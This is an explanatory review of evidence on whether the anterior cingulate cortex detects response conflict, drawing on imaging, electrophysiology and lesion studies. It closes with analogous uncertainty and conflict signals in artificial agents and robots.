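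In the scanner, 13 people watched pairs of letters, one letter at a time. They pressed the target button if the pair was an A followed by an X, and a different button for any other pair. Most pairs were A then X, so the target button was right for 87.5 percent of the pairs that began with A and 87.5 percent of those that ended with X. Pressing it therefore became the prepotent, or default, response.

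| Pair | Share of trials | Is the target response tempting but wrong? | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then X | 70% | No, it is correct | 1.5% |
| A, then another letter | 10% | Yes, because of the A | 6.5% |
| Another letter, then X | 10% | Yes, because of the X | 6.2% |
| Neither A nor X | 10% | No | 1.9% |

People made too few errors for a good comparison, so in a second condition the researchers removed 90 percent of the pixels from the letters, which raised the error rate from 2.5 to 29.8 percent. The ACC was more active on errors than on correct responses. When the letters were clear and people responded correctly, it was also more active for the two pairs in which the target response was tempting but wrong. The two effects overlapped in a small patch of cortex. Parts of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex also responded to errors, but not to conflict on correct trials.

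A pure error detector shouldn't respond to correct answers, so the result counts against the ACC being one. It is weaker evidence that the ACC responds to conflict in particular. The pairs in the last row of the table were just as rare as the conflicting ones, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. However, people also made the most errors on the conflicting pairs, so a signal of learned error likelihood would give the same result. Carter and colleagues themselves described the ACC as detecting conditions in which errors are likely, seven years before Brown and Braver turned a similar idea into a rival theory.

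### Detecting the need for control or supplying it

More activity on difficult trials could also mean that the ACC exerts control. According to one influential theory, it helps select which object a person acts on, a process called selection-for-action. Both theories predict more activity on incongruent trials than on congruent ones.

The two accounts predict different ACC activity when one incongruent flanker trial follows another. The first trial should increase control, leaving less conflict on the second. If the ACC supplies control, it should be more active on that second trial than on an incongruent trial that follows a congruent one. If it detects conflict, the opposite should hold, because control is weaker after a congruent trial.

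In *Conflict monitoring versus selection-for-action in anterior cingulate cortex* (1999), Botvinick and colleagues used functional MRI to test whether the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) detects conflict or carries out selection-for-action. The ACC was more active on trials with high conflict and weak selection-for-action, which favoured conflict detection.

In one sentence of the 2001 paper, Botvinick and colleagues stated the opposite result, that activity was greater when the preceding trial was incongruent "and, thus, when control was relatively weak". This is almost certainly a mistake, because they had just explained that control is stronger after incongruent trials. The 1999 abstract links greater activity to high conflict and weak selection, which fits only incongruent trials that follow congruent ones.

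Carter, Macdonald and colleagues (2000), in *Parsing executive processes*, used the same approach with the Stroop task and 12 people. When incongruent words were common rather than rare, participants coped with them better and the ACC responded less to each one.

Together these experiments make it unlikely that the ACC was supplying the control in these tasks, but they don't rule out that it was responding to surprise. An incongruent word is less expected when such words are rare, and people may also expect each trial to resemble the last, as Gratton and colleagues proposed.

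### From one trial to the next

If the ACC's signal strengthens control, more ACC activity on one trial should be followed by better control on the next. Kerns and colleagues (2004), in *Anterior Cingulate Conflict Monitoring and Adjustments in Control*, tested this in 23 people doing the Stroop task, with a new word every three seconds. They analysed only trials where neither the word nor the ink colour repeated, to address the objection Mayr and colleagues had raised in 2003.

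People responded to incongruent words 56 milliseconds faster after another incongruent word than after a congruent one. The anterior cingulate was also less active on the second of two consecutive incongruent trials, which agrees with the 1999 result.

The researchers then divided those second trials into fast and slow ones. The ACC had been more active on the trial before a fast response, but when the second trial was congruent, it had been more active before a slow one. A general change in alertness is an unlikely explanation, since it should speed up both kinds of trial. The pattern looks more like a tighter focus on ink colour.

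Activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was higher on trials with larger adjustments, and anterior cingulate activity on a conflict or error trial predicted prefrontal activity on the next trial. The correlation remained after Kerns and colleagues removed the variation each area shared with a left temporal region that also responded to the task. They acknowledged that some other area might still be driving both.

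This is the most direct imaging evidence for the feedback loop. However, only 30 percent of the trials were incongruent, so learned pairings of words and ink colours could have produced some of the adjustment, even with repetitions removed.

The study also couldn't show how the ACC engages control. Kerns and colleagues favoured the account used in the 2001 simulations, in which conflict strengthens the current goal but doesn't determine what that goal is.

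### The brain wave that follows an error

Two laboratories independently discovered the error-related negativity (ERN) in 1989 and 1990. It is a negative voltage at the scalp that usually starts around when the muscles begin a wrong response and peaks 100 to 150 milliseconds later. It occurs even when no one tells people they were wrong.

The 2001 flanker simulation showed how the error signal could arise in a system that doesn't already have the right answer. Random noise sometimes partly activated the wrong response before the letters appeared. If this early activation was strong enough, the wrong response reached its threshold first and the model made an error. The model kept processing the letters, so activation of the correct response continued to build after the wrong one had been made. Both were briefly active, and energy peaked just after the error.

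The table illustrates this with invented activations. Energy is their product, as in the earlier examples.

| Time from the key press | Correct trial: right and wrong response | Energy | Error trial: right and wrong response | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms before | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.05 |
| At the press | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 100 ms after | 0.9 and 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.36 |
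| 200 ms after | 0.9 and 0 | 0 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.16 |

Muscle recordings support this. In a 1999 flanker experiment by Gehring and Fencsik, participants gave one response with the left hand and the other with the right. When they corrected an error, the muscles of both hands were typically active together for a moment, and the ERN coincided with that overlap.

Dehaene and colleagues found in 1994 that when people had to wait two seconds before responding, their errors produced no ERN. Botvinick and colleagues argue that the competition between responses is over by then. A comparison with the correct response might also explain the result, even though the brain could make that comparison after two seconds as well as after none. People who still make an error after a two-second wait have probably misread the stimulus, so the brain would be comparing their response with the wrong standard.

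### A prediction about timing

The simulation predicts that difficult trials ending in a correct response also produce a burst of conflict, but before the key press. An error-detection account wouldn't predict this burst. If researchers align their recordings to the key press, they should find a related wave before it on these trials and no ERN after it, however difficult the trial was.

In 2004, Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen identified that earlier wave as the N2, a negative voltage that appears before the response over much the same part of the scalp. In their flanker experiment, the N2 was larger on incongruent trials that people got right, and its estimated source was consistent with that of the ERN. In later work, it grew steadily as stimuli became more incompatible and was smaller on the next incompatible trial, as expected if people had increased their control.

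Their model also predicts a larger ERN after errors on congruent trials, even though those trials are easier. When someone presses left for a row of letters that all call for right, every letter continues to activate the correct response, whereas on an incongruent trial only the middle letter does. Results from people agreed with this prediction. This agreement is better evidence for the model than the general resemblance between energy and the ERN, because an account based only on difficulty would suggest the opposite.

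On this account the ERN depends on the right response arriving late, so a habit that stays unopposed shouldn't produce one.

Even when there is an ERN, the person may not notice the error. In 2001 Nieuwenhuis and colleagues asked people to look away from a flash. Their eyes sometimes darted towards it first, often without their knowing. The ERN was about as large for these unnoticed errors as for noticed ones, but a later, positive wave was much stronger when people knew they had erred. Other studies have found a larger ERN for noticed errors, so the relationship is still disputed. The 2001 result suggests that a conflict signal in the brain is not always enough to make a person aware of a mistake.

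### Conflict or just more time

Conflict slows people down, so a brain area that worked steadily throughout each trial would show more activity on incongruent trials even if it had nothing to do with conflict. This is hard to check because blood oxygen responds slowly. In the study by Kerns and colleagues, the MRI signal peaked about five seconds after the word appeared, and at that resolution a short burst of strong activity can look much like a longer period of weak activity.

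In one version of the Stroop task, some conflicting words named a colour that was a possible answer, and others named a colour that was never an answer. The anterior cingulate was active only for the first kind, which suggests that it responds to competition between responses and not to other mismatches. But people were slower overall in the blocks that contained the first kind, so the activity may instead reflect slower responding.

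In 2011 Grinband and colleagues made this into a general objection. They reported that activity in the region rose with response time, and that congruency had no effect once they accounted for response time. They concluded that the region is sensitive to time on task rather than to response conflict or the likelihood of error. They also pointed out that its activity can increase with time even when a person isn't making a decision.

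Yeung, Cohen and Botvinick replied the same year that their critics had misunderstood what the theory predicts. In the conflict model, response time and conflict rise together, even among trials of the same type. A congruent trial can be slow because noise initially favored the wrong response, in which case the trial also involves conflict. Comparing congruent and incongruent trials with equal response times therefore removes much of the difference in conflict too.

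The reply works as a defence, but if conflict and time rise together this closely, the many studies that found more ACC activity on incongruent trials aren't strong evidence for conflict either.

Errors are a better test of the time-on-task explanation, because people usually make them quickly in speeded tasks. In 2010 Carp and colleagues reanalysed an earlier imaging study, correcting for differences in average response time. The effect of congruency disappeared, but the region was still more active on errors than on correct responses. Time on task before the response can't explain that difference, but conflict after the response could. Surprise could also explain it, since errors are usually unexpected, and Alexander and Brown's model reproduces much of the same imaging data without any competition between responses.

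### Looking for conflict neurons

If the ACC detects conflict, one might expect to find neurons there that fire when two responses compete, whichever two they are. In 2003 Ito and colleagues looked for them in monkeys. A monkey had to move its eyes to a target unless a signal told it to hold still. When it managed to stop, the command to move and the command to stay had been active together, so a conflict neuron should have fired. The researchers found neurons that responded to errors and others that responded to rewards, expected or missing, but none that responded to this conflict. (One of them was Joshua Brown, who later worked on both the error-likelihood and the surprise models.)

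In 2000 the same laboratory had found neurons that did respond to conflict in the supplementary eye field, a nearby area that helps control eye movements. In 2005 Nakamura and colleagues suggested a reason such neurons might not be conflict detectors. Suppose an area has 100 neurons that prefer leftward movements and 100 that prefer rightward ones (the numbers are invented). A stimulus that calls only for a leftward movement activates the first 100. A stimulus that calls for both movements might partly activate all 200, raising total activity even though no neuron is detecting conflict. An MRI scanner combines the activity of huge numbers of neurons, so it couldn't distinguish this rise from the activity of real conflict detectors.

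Defenders of the theory can reply that eye movements may be a special case, or that the relevant part of the monkey's ACC doesn't correspond exactly to the human one. The monkey evidence also became less one-sided in 2015, when Ebitz and Platt found ACC neurons that signalled conflict between tasks, as when a distracting picture competes with what the animal is supposed to be doing.

The clearest evidence in people comes from a 2012 study by Sheth and colleagues, who recorded about 60 ACC neurons in six patients having surgery for obsessive-compulsive disorder. During the recordings, the patients did a task with conflicting digits. Individual neurons fired more when the task was harder, and their firing also depended on how hard the previous trial had been. Conflict effects in people therefore appear in single neurons, not only when a scanner adds many neurons together. But the researchers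 interpreted the activity as a continually updated prediction of how demanding the task would be, which is broader than a measure of competing responses.

In a 2019 study, Fu and colleagues recorded from patients doing the Stroop task and found neurons that responded to errors. On individual trials, the firing of these neurons correlated with the size of an ERN recorded inside the brain. Both signals appeared first in the pre-supplementary motor area, which lies just above the ACC and helps prepare actions, and about 50 milliseconds later in the ACC. Researchers had long placed the source of the ERN in the ACC, although from the start they couldn't rule out the motor areas next to it. If the signal starts in the pre-supplementary motor area, the ACC may receive the error signal from elsewhere rather than detect the error itself.

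In a larger 2022 study, Fu and colleagues recorded well over a thousand neurons in the two areas while patients did two different tasks. Some neurons signalled conflict, some signalled errors, and some tracked how probable conflict was. These types were mixed in the same tissue. Part of the conflict signal was common to both tasks and part was specific to one. Some neurons signalled conflict only after the response, and their activity helped update the estimate of how likely conflict would be next time.

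The debate over whether the anterior cingulate responds to conflict or to expectation therefore looks partly mistaken, because the same area carries signals of both. This may also explain why imaging data have supported each theory. The part of the signal that is common across tasks is a little surprising, because control carries over poorly from one task to another in reaction-time experiments. Perhaps the brain does produce a general signal but uses it differently depending on the task.

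The patients had epilepsy or severe psychiatric illness, and their doctors chose where to place the electrodes, so the recorded neurons aren't a random sample of human ACC neurons. Still, the recordings are strong evidence that the human ACC carries at least some information about conflict.

### Carrying a signal and using it

A car's engine gets louder as the car goes faster, but the noise doesn't measure the speed. A speedometer measures the speed without affecting it, and cruise control both measures and changes it. A recording that showed only that something in the car rises with speed would fit all three.

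ACC activity could be part of the loop that tightens control, or it could be a by-product of preparing two responses at once that has little effect on anything else. The link Kerns and colleagues found between ACC activity and the next trial supports the first possibility, but a third area could produce the same correlation by sending its signal to both the ACC and the prefrontal cortex. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to change what the ACC does, or find people in whom it no longer works, and see whether those people stop adjusting.

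## Brain damage: is the anterior cingulate needed?

Damage to the frontal lobes can leave people unable to drop a response that is no longer right. Psychologists knew this decades before anyone proposed that the ACC monitors conflict, and these patients helped shape the idea of a supervisory attentional system. Later, researchers looked for patients with damage to the ACC itself, to see whether they still adjusted control.

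### Cards, colours and cups

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by the colour, shape or number of the symbols on them. The tester doesn't reveal the rule and says only "right" or "wrong" after each card. After ten correct cards in a row, the tester changes the rule without saying so. In 1964, Brenda Milner reported on patients whose surgeons had removed part of their frontal lobes to treat epilepsy. These patients often kept sorting by the old rule, even though the tester kept telling them they were wrong. Some could explain what the test required but still didn't do it.

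Milner's patients heard "wrong" on card after card, so they made these errors because they had trouble using the signal. Norman, by contrast, got no warning as he drove past the turn to the fish store.

In 1974 Perret gave the Stroop task to 118 patients with damage in different parts of the brain, and those with left frontal damage did worst. Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues call this the first neuropsychological study of the task in *Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex* (2024). In the Stroop task the rule stays the same throughout, so the patients' difficulty was in overriding the habit of reading.

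In 1983, the neurologist François Lhermitte described a different problem, in which some patients with frontal damage used whatever he put in front of them. They poured water from a jug into a glass and drank it, and they put on spectacles even over a pair they were already wearing. He called this utilisation behaviour. The patients may have thought that he wanted them to use the objects, but in 1989 Shallice and colleagues described a man who also picked up and used nearby things while he was supposed to be doing unrelated tests.

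Damage to a single supervisor would produce both sticking to an old rule and grabbing every new object, even though these look like opposite faults. The table uses the same invented rules as the example of Norman's drive. Each schema loses an amount equal to half its rival's input, the threshold is 0.5, and supervision adds 0.5 to the intended action and subtracts 0.3 from its rival. In the sorting example, the starting inputs are 0.9 for the old rule and 0.5 for the new one. In the example with the doctor, they are 0.8 for drinking from a cup on the doctor's desk and 0.4 for listening to the doctor.

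| Situation | Supervisor | Rival action, net | Intended action, net | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cards after the rule changes | Working | 0.10 | 0.70 | New rule |
| Sorting cards after the rule changes | Damaged | 0.65 | 0.05 | Old rule |
| Talking to a doctor with a cup in view | Working | 0.05 | 0.65 | Listening |
| Talking to a doctor with a cup in view | Damaged | 0.60 | 0.00 | Drinking |

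Without supervisory attention, a person does whichever action has the strongest trigger. They get stuck if that is the action they have just been doing, and get distracted if the trigger is an object that has just come into view.

A theory that predicts both faults could fit any result. To test it properly, researchers would need to first measure how strongly a situation triggers each action, and then observe what the patient does.

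### Three patients in a shopping street

In 1991 Shallice and Burgess reported on three patients with frontal injuries who did well on intelligence tests and most of the standard tests for frontal damage, yet had serious trouble organising their daily lives. The researchers sent them to a shopping street with a list of errands, such as buying a loaf of brown bread, being at a certain place at a certain time, and finding out some facts to write on a postcard. They also had to follow rules, such as not entering a shop without buying something. Compared with healthy people, the patients worked inefficiently, broke more rules and made more mistakes on the errands.

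In a laboratory test, the tester starts every trial and so keeps reminding the patient of the task, but nobody does this in a shopping street. Shallice and Burgess suggested that when people form an intention, they also set up a marker, which later flags that some part of a situation shouldn't be treated as routine. If the marker doesn't become active at the right moment, the person carries on as usual.

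Norman needed a marker of this kind at the junction. The proposal describes the missing step better than the conflict and surprise theories do, but it doesn't explain how the marker becomes active on time. We also can't tell from three patients with large injuries which part of the brain is responsible. The study is still a reason to be careful with the evidence on the ACC, because most of it comes from the sort of structured test these patients could pass.

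### Patients with cingulate damage

Damage limited to the ACC is uncommon, partly because strokes rarely affect the inner surface of the frontal lobes. In 2005 Fellows and Farah tested four patients whose damage included the upper part of the ACC, where most imaging studies find the conflict signal. *Dissociable Processes of Cognitive Control during Error and Non-Error Conflicts* reports that these patients adjusted normally when the researchers varied the amount of response conflict in Stroop and go/no-go tasks. A later study found the same with the flanker task. In other studies, people whose ACC had been destroyed still slowed down after errors.

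Some researchers have found losses after ACC damage. Di Pellegrino, Ciaramelli and Làdavas (2007) reported that patients with damage to the front part of the ACC didn't show the usual congruency sequence effect in the Simon task. Maier and di Pellegrino (2012) found a similar loss in a task with emotional content. Ochsner and colleagues (2001) tested one patient before and after surgery on the ACC and compared her with eight healthy people. After the operation, she was worse at choosing an unpractised response over an automatic one.

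Detecting errors may depend on the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) more than monitoring conflict does. Modirrousta and Fellows (2008), in *Dorsal medial prefrontal cortex plays a necessary role in rapid error prediction*, compared five patients with 19 healthy people and concluded that the upper medial frontal cortex, which includes part of the ACC, is needed to predict errors quickly. They also found it remarkable how hard it had been to show that the ACC is necessary for conflict monitoring or control.

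Boschin, Brkic and colleagues (2016), in *Distinct Roles for the Anterior Cingulate and Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortices During Conflict*, tested six patients on a version of card sorting in which two rules could conflict. Patients with more damage to the ACC adjusted normally after conflict, whereas damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex abolished the adjustment. Mansouri, Buckley and Tanaka had found the same pattern in monkeys in 2007. The conflict-monitoring theory correctly predicts the effect of dorsolateral damage, since that area is supposed to apply the control. But the ACC is supposed to detect the conflict, so damage there should have abolished the adjustment too.

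A much larger study, by Gläscher and colleagues (2012), found more of a role for the ACC. It mapped the brain damage of 344 patients, 165 of them with frontal injuries. The four tests of control included card sorting and the Stroop task (Bownds, 2012, *Distinct prefrontal areas regulating*). Stroop performance, considered separately, depended on the left dorsolateral cortex, but a factor common to the control tests, related to switching between rules, depended on the front part of the ACC. So the ACC might matter more for leaving an old rule than for resisting a competing word.

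### Before and after surgery

Natural injuries vary in size and location, and nobody has measured the patient's performance before the injury. Surgery avoids both problems. Surgeons sometimes treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder with a cingulotomy, destroying a few cubic centimetres of the ACC on both sides with a heated electrode.

Sheth, Mian and colleagues (2012) recorded ACC neurons in six patients and retested four of them immediately after this operation (*Human Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex Neurons Mediate Ongoing Behavioral Adaptation*). The patients saw three digits and pressed the button for the one that differed from the other two. For 331, the correct button was the left one, which stood for 1, even though the 1 appeared on the right.

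Surgery barely changed the patients' accuracy, with errors on 1.4 percent of trials before it and 1.3 percent after. They also remained slower on trials with more interference. But their speed no longer depended on whether the previous trial was easy or hard, as it had before surgery. Sheth and colleagues concluded that the ACC is needed for adjusting from one trial to the next but not for doing the task. The conflict-monitoring theory predicts this result, because someone who loses the monitor should still be able to follow instructions.

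However, the study had no comparison group, and the patients had more practice by the second test. Van Steenbergen, Haasnoot and colleagues (2015), in *Practice explains abolished behavioural adaptation after human dorsal anterior cingulate cortex lesions*, repeated the experiment with a 23-minute documentary about house building instead of the operation. The table shows the size of the congruency sequence effect.

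| Group | Before the film | After the film |
|---|---|---|
| 7 students | 38 ms | −41 ms |
| 6 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder | 73 ms | 9 ms |

The adjustment disappeared in people who had not had ACC surgery, so practice or tiredness could have produced the surgical result. The paper's title says that practice explains the result, but the discussion claims only that the surgical evidence is inconclusive. The data justify no more than this, because surgery and practice could each have reduced the adjustment. Van Steenbergen and colleagues also point out that the task doesn't rule out effects of repeated stimuli or learned pairings, so some of the adjustment may not have been cognitive control.

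Six patients are also too few to show that an adjustment has been lost. Their sequence effect was 9 milliseconds, but the reported statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about −50 to 68 milliseconds, so the patients could still have had an effect of ordinary size.

### One sheet of coloured words

Larger studies of the Stroop task have also produced conflicting results about the ACC. In a 2016 study of 15 cingulotomy patients, those with larger lesions did worse. A study of 63 patients also linked performance to the ACC, but a comparison of 16 patients with ACC damage and 15 without found no significant difference. Cipolotti and colleagues tried to resolve the disagreement with a larger sample.

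(Two database records carry their title. Cipolotti and colleagues published the version of record in the journal *Cortex* in November 2024. The other record has an April date and the identifier of an unrelated paper, *Computational limits to the legibility of the imaged human brain* (2024), so it is a faulty duplicate and not a second study.)

The sample included 176 patients with damage on one side of the brain and 81 healthy people. The damage was in the frontal lobes in 102 patients and further back in the other 74. The Stroop test was a sheet of 112 colour words, each in a conflicting ink colour. The score was the number of ink colours a person named correctly in two minutes, adjusted upwards for anyone who finished early.

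| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Healthy | 108.7 |
| Left frontal damage | 77.4 |
| Right frontal damage | 94.2 |
| Left posterior damage | 94.0 |
| Right posterior damage | 108.4 |

Both frontal groups scored below the healthy group, but only the left frontal group scored reliably below patients with posterior damage. Judging by the degrees of freedom, these comparisons included 112 patients and 42 healthy people, so some people in the sample seem not to have had a usable Stroop score.

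The researchers then mapped which damage went with low scores. Strokes follow blood vessels and tend to damage the same neighbouring areas together, so a simple map can link low scores to the wrong area. To address this, the researchers modelled which areas tend to be damaged together separately from which areas, when damaged, go with poor performance. For comparison with imaging, they used a database of 13,459 studies to find the part of the inner frontal surface that is consistently active in Stroop experiments, and this region closely matched the ACC.

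Low Stroop scores were associated with damage to the left side of the frontal lobe and nearby temporal areas, but not with damage to the ACC. The researchers also compared statistical models that predicted the scores from damage to different areas, using a measure on which lower is better. The model based on the left-sided areas scored 6.37, the ACC model 12.16, and the combined model 13.27, so adding the ACC made the prediction worse.

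Cipolotti and colleagues checked whether enough of their patients had ACC damage for an effect to show. They asked people to list words beginning with S, and performance depended on medial frontal areas, including part of the ACC. The sample could therefore reveal effects of damage there, which makes their null result much more convincing than those from a handful of patients.

It's less convincing as evidence about monitoring, because every word on the sheet was incongruent, so the test couldn't measure how people adjust after a conflict. Cipolotti and colleagues reply that the distinction doesn't matter, because losing either control itself or its adjustment should lower the total score. They are right about the direction of the effect, since in the 2001 model a run of conflicting words should keep raising control, and this wouldn't happen in a person without a monitor.

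But the loss could be very small. In the Stroop experiment by Kerns and colleagues, people responded 56 milliseconds faster to an incongruent word when the previous word was also incongruent. Healthy people took about 1.10 seconds per word on the sheet, so a patient who lost all of that benefit would take about 1.16 seconds and name about 103 words in two minutes instead of nearly 109. Healthy people's scores had a standard deviation of 20, so a difference of five or six words would be easy to miss.

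### Can one part of the brain detect conflict?

Cipolotti and colleagues also argue that the theory was bound to fail, for three reasons that don't depend on their patients. They first argue that complex behaviour doesn't need a separate controller, because large language models produce it without one. This shows that a controller isn't logically necessary, but the brain might still have one.

They also object to the word "detect". They argue that a person can detect a flash because it could happen without the person noticing, but neurons are directly connected and don't observe one another, so calling one a detector brings back a spectator inside the head. Yet in a weaker sense, a detector only needs an output that usually tracks some quantity and sometimes fails to. The unit that computes energy in the 2001 model would meet that standard if noise affected it. The program that registered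 when Pomerleau's steering network gave conflicting outputs for two roads did meet it.

Their third and most serious argument is that whether two actions conflict depends on the person's goal. When someone is typing "kilo", hitting L instead of O is no smaller an error than hitting T, even though L is next to O. A useful conflict signal would therefore have to take account of the person's goals and all the available actions. But that is what the controller is supposed to work out, so it would have to solve the problem before it could receive the signal that there was one.

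This argument isn't fatal, because energy measures only the competition between responses, not how wrong an action is, and it can be a useful sign without being accurate. But the argument suggests that a monitor would have to learn from outcomes, or inherit through evolution, how much conflict should trigger a reaction. Cipolotti and colleagues accept that evolution could build in simple biases of this kind, but doubt that these could support the full range of purposeful behaviour. A monitor that only adjusts the strength of control wouldn't need to support that full range.

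### Why scans and lesions disagree

Imaging shows that the ACC is more active when responses conflict, yet patients who have lost much of it can still do the Stroop task. Both findings can be true, because an area can be active during a task without being necessary for it.

Other areas may take over when the ACC is damaged. All the lesions in the 2024 study were on one side, so the ACC on the other side was mostly intact. Also, 78 of the 102 frontal patients had tumours, and a slow-growing tumour gives the brain time to reorganise. But Sheth and colleagues tested their patients within minutes or hours of damage to both sides, and those patients did the task as well as before. One of Fellows and Farah's patients also had extensive damage on both sides and performed like the others. Slow reorganisation therefore can't explain why people can do these tasks without much of the ACC, though it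 may explain why some patients still adjust after a conflict.

Studies probably disagree about that adjustment mainly because their samples are small. Most of the studies that measured it directly in patients with ACC damage had fewer than ten such patients, and the effect is only a few tens of milliseconds in most experiments. Some studies are therefore likely to miss a real loss of the adjustment, and others to find one by chance.

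Damage beyond the ACC could explain some of the positive results. For example, the two patients in *Cognitive functioning after medial frontal lobe damage including the anterior cingulate cortex* (Baird, Dewar and colleagues, 2006) had damage that extended past the ACC. A lesion that also reached the pre-supplementary motor area might remove the place where the error signal first appeared in the recordings by Fu and colleagues.

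The ACC's signal might also help without being necessary. If conflict is only one of several signs that control is too weak, as Shenhav and colleagues proposed, a brain that lost the ACC's signal could rely on the others. *Dissociable Processes* gives some support from imaging. In a task that required people to cancel a response, several other areas that responded to conflict also influenced later prefrontal activity, apparently without going through the ACC. But patients would be just as unimpaired if the ACC's signal were a by-product that the rest of the brain doesn't use, so the lesion studies can't yet show which explanation is right. They do make it unlikely that all control depends on a single signal from the ACC.

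ACC damage may disrupt the brain's response to outcomes more clearly than its response to conflict. In *Lesions of anterior cingulate cortex disrupt an electrophysiological signature of goal completion*, Oerlemans, Alejandro and colleagues (2026) recorded scalp voltages from 68 people with frontal strokes. The participants chose left or right in a simulated maze and then saw a fruit that indicated whether they had chosen correctly. About 0.3 seconds after feedback, the voltage normally differs between good and bad news. The average peak of this difference was 0.81 microvolts in 62 of the patients, but only 0.05 in the six with damage to the rear part of the right ACC.

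Six patients are again very few. The result was significant only when the researchers looked at areas they had chosen in advance, not when they searched the whole map. Still, they had predicted the location from earlier recordings inside the brain. If the finding holds, ACC damage weakens a signal that would help the professor when his usual door doesn't open, but that signal wouldn't help Norman before the turn. Feedback in the maze was random, so nobody could improve by learning from it, and the experiment couldn't show whether people with the weaker signal take longer to give up a habit that has stopped working.

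## Override signals for artificial agents

In an artificial agent, researchers can record a candidate signal at every step, then switch it off and run the same task again. To find out what the ACC's signal does in humans, they have to rely on the few people who have lost it. An agent also has something like a habit, because its policy, the learned rule that gives each available action a probability, keeps favouring what worked in training even if the situation has changed.

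Each signal proposed for people has a rough counterpart in such an agent.

| Signal in people | Counterpart in an agent | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Response conflict | Similar probabilities for different actions, or disagreement between two sources of proposed actions | A policy, or two sources |
| Surprise | Error in predicting what follows an action | A model that predicts outcomes |
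| Expected value of control | Estimate of whether more computation would pay for itself | Estimates of the gain and the cost |
| Norman and Shallice's list of situations | Fixed rules for novel or dangerous situations | A way to recognise those situations |

These are analogies between designs. If an agent works well with one of them, that doesn't show that the brain uses it too.

### A delivery robot at a closed door

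Suppose a delivery robot has learned to enter a building by the front door. Its policy gives the front door a probability of 0.95 and the side door 0.05. Entropy, the measure of evenness in Berlyne's formula for conflict, is:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For this policy, H is 0.95 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 4.32, or 0.29 bits. If both doors had a probability of 0.5, H would be 1 bit, the maximum for two actions. An engineer might program the robot to stop and plan whenever entropy exceeds 0.5 bits, which happens when the probability of the favoured door drops below about 0.89.

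If builders close the front door for renovations but nothing along the robot's route looks different, the policy still gives the front door 0.95. Entropy therefore stays at 0.29 bits, and the robot doesn't stop to plan. Entropy measures how settled the policy is, not whether it is right, and energy has the same weakness.

The robot might also have a model that predicts, with a probability of 0.9, that the front door will open. The surprise of an event with probability p is −log₂ p, so the surprise is 0.15 bits if the door opens and 3.3 bits if it stays shut. This signal is much clearer, but it comes only after the robot has driven to the door and tried it. A delivery robot loses a little time this way, but a program that learns of its mistake only after deleting the wrong files may be unable to restore them.

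Estimating whether more computation is worthwhile doesn't solve the problem either. If a wasted trip takes 120 seconds and checking the building's notices takes 30, the robot shouldn't check when it estimates a 10 percent chance of a closed door, because checking would save only 12 seconds of travel on average. Checking saves time overall only if that chance is above 25 percent, and the robot estimates it from the same out-of-date experience that shaped its policy.

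A second source of proposed actions can help, depending on what information it has. The table shows how often the policy and a second source would pick different doors if each picked at random according to its own probabilities.

| Second source | Front door | Side door | Its entropy | Chance of different picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the policy | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.29 bits | 10% |
| A planner with the old map | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.47 bits | 14% |
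| A planner that uses the maintenance calendar | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.47 bits | 86% |

The two planners have the same entropy, but only the one with the calendar disagrees strongly with the policy. Conflict can therefore warn that a confident habit no longer fits before the robot acts, provided that the second source has information the habit lacks. The robot has to consult that source even when its policy is confident, because the policy will still be confident on the day the robot needs the calendar. The calendar can also be wrong. If it still lists building work that has finished, it will raise a false alarm.

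### Early machines with a supervisor

Soar, the problem-solving program from 1987, used a form of conflict as its trigger. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) describes how the program opens a smaller problem when it can't choose an operator, Soar's term for a possible step. It applies the solution to the original problem and stores it as a new rule, which can settle the same choice next time without an impasse. This makes the program faster but also removes the trigger, much as practice removes conflict in people.

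By 2004 researchers in Britain had built a version of Norman and Shallice's theory into a simulated robot called Penny, controlled by about 700 artificial neurons. Penny looked for food, picked it up and carried it home. A contention scheduler chose between behaviours such as turning towards food and turning towards home, and a supervisor compared the choice with a plan stored in memory.

In one demonstration, more food appeared while Penny was carrying some home. The new food triggered a turn towards it, and the scheduler selected that turn. The wrong command reached a motor for less than a tenth of a second before the supervisor detected that the turn wasn't in the plan and suppressed it.

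The builders then damaged the supervisor in two ways. When they blocked its suppressing signal, Penny went towards the new food before taking the first item home, rather like Lhermitte's patients. When they instead let the supervisor register a behaviour only once Penny was carrying it out, the robot kept switching between the new food and home, because the suppression ended each time the wrong movement stopped, and the movement began again.

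Penny's stored plan gave it an independent source of proposed actions. But its builders supplied that plan, because they hadn't yet implemented the part of the supervisor that would create one. Unlike Norman, Penny therefore couldn't forget its errand, so the demonstrations don't show how an agent would recover an intention that had faded.

Cooper had meanwhile extended the coffee-making program's approach to packing a lunch box, with some basic supervision. After attempting all the necessary steps, the new program checked whether it had achieved the intended result, and kept the plan active if it hadn't. Such a check could have detected that the coffee was still black.

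### Uncertainty as a reason to ask for help

Entropy is a convenient trigger because a policy already supplies the probabilities needed to calculate it. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026) uses it to train an agent with help from a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. The method divides entropy by its maximum to give a value between 0 and 1. When this value is above a fixed threshold, the agent takes the action suggested by the vision-language model. Below the threshold, it follows its own policy.

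This suits a beginner, whose policy still has no clearly preferred action in many situations. But if the delivery robot had only two actions, its score would be 0.29, and with any threshold above that it would go to the closed door without consulting the teacher.

Even where entropy varies, it separates correct responses from errors only moderately well. *ExpSeek* (2026) tested it in agents that search the web, and *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested it in vision-language models on 1,000 questions from POPE, a test of whether models report objects that aren't in an image. Both used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen error has higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct response. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

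| System | Where entropy was measured | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ExpSeek web agents | Steps before the answer | 0.62 |
| ExpSeek web agents | Answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Answer | 0.49 |
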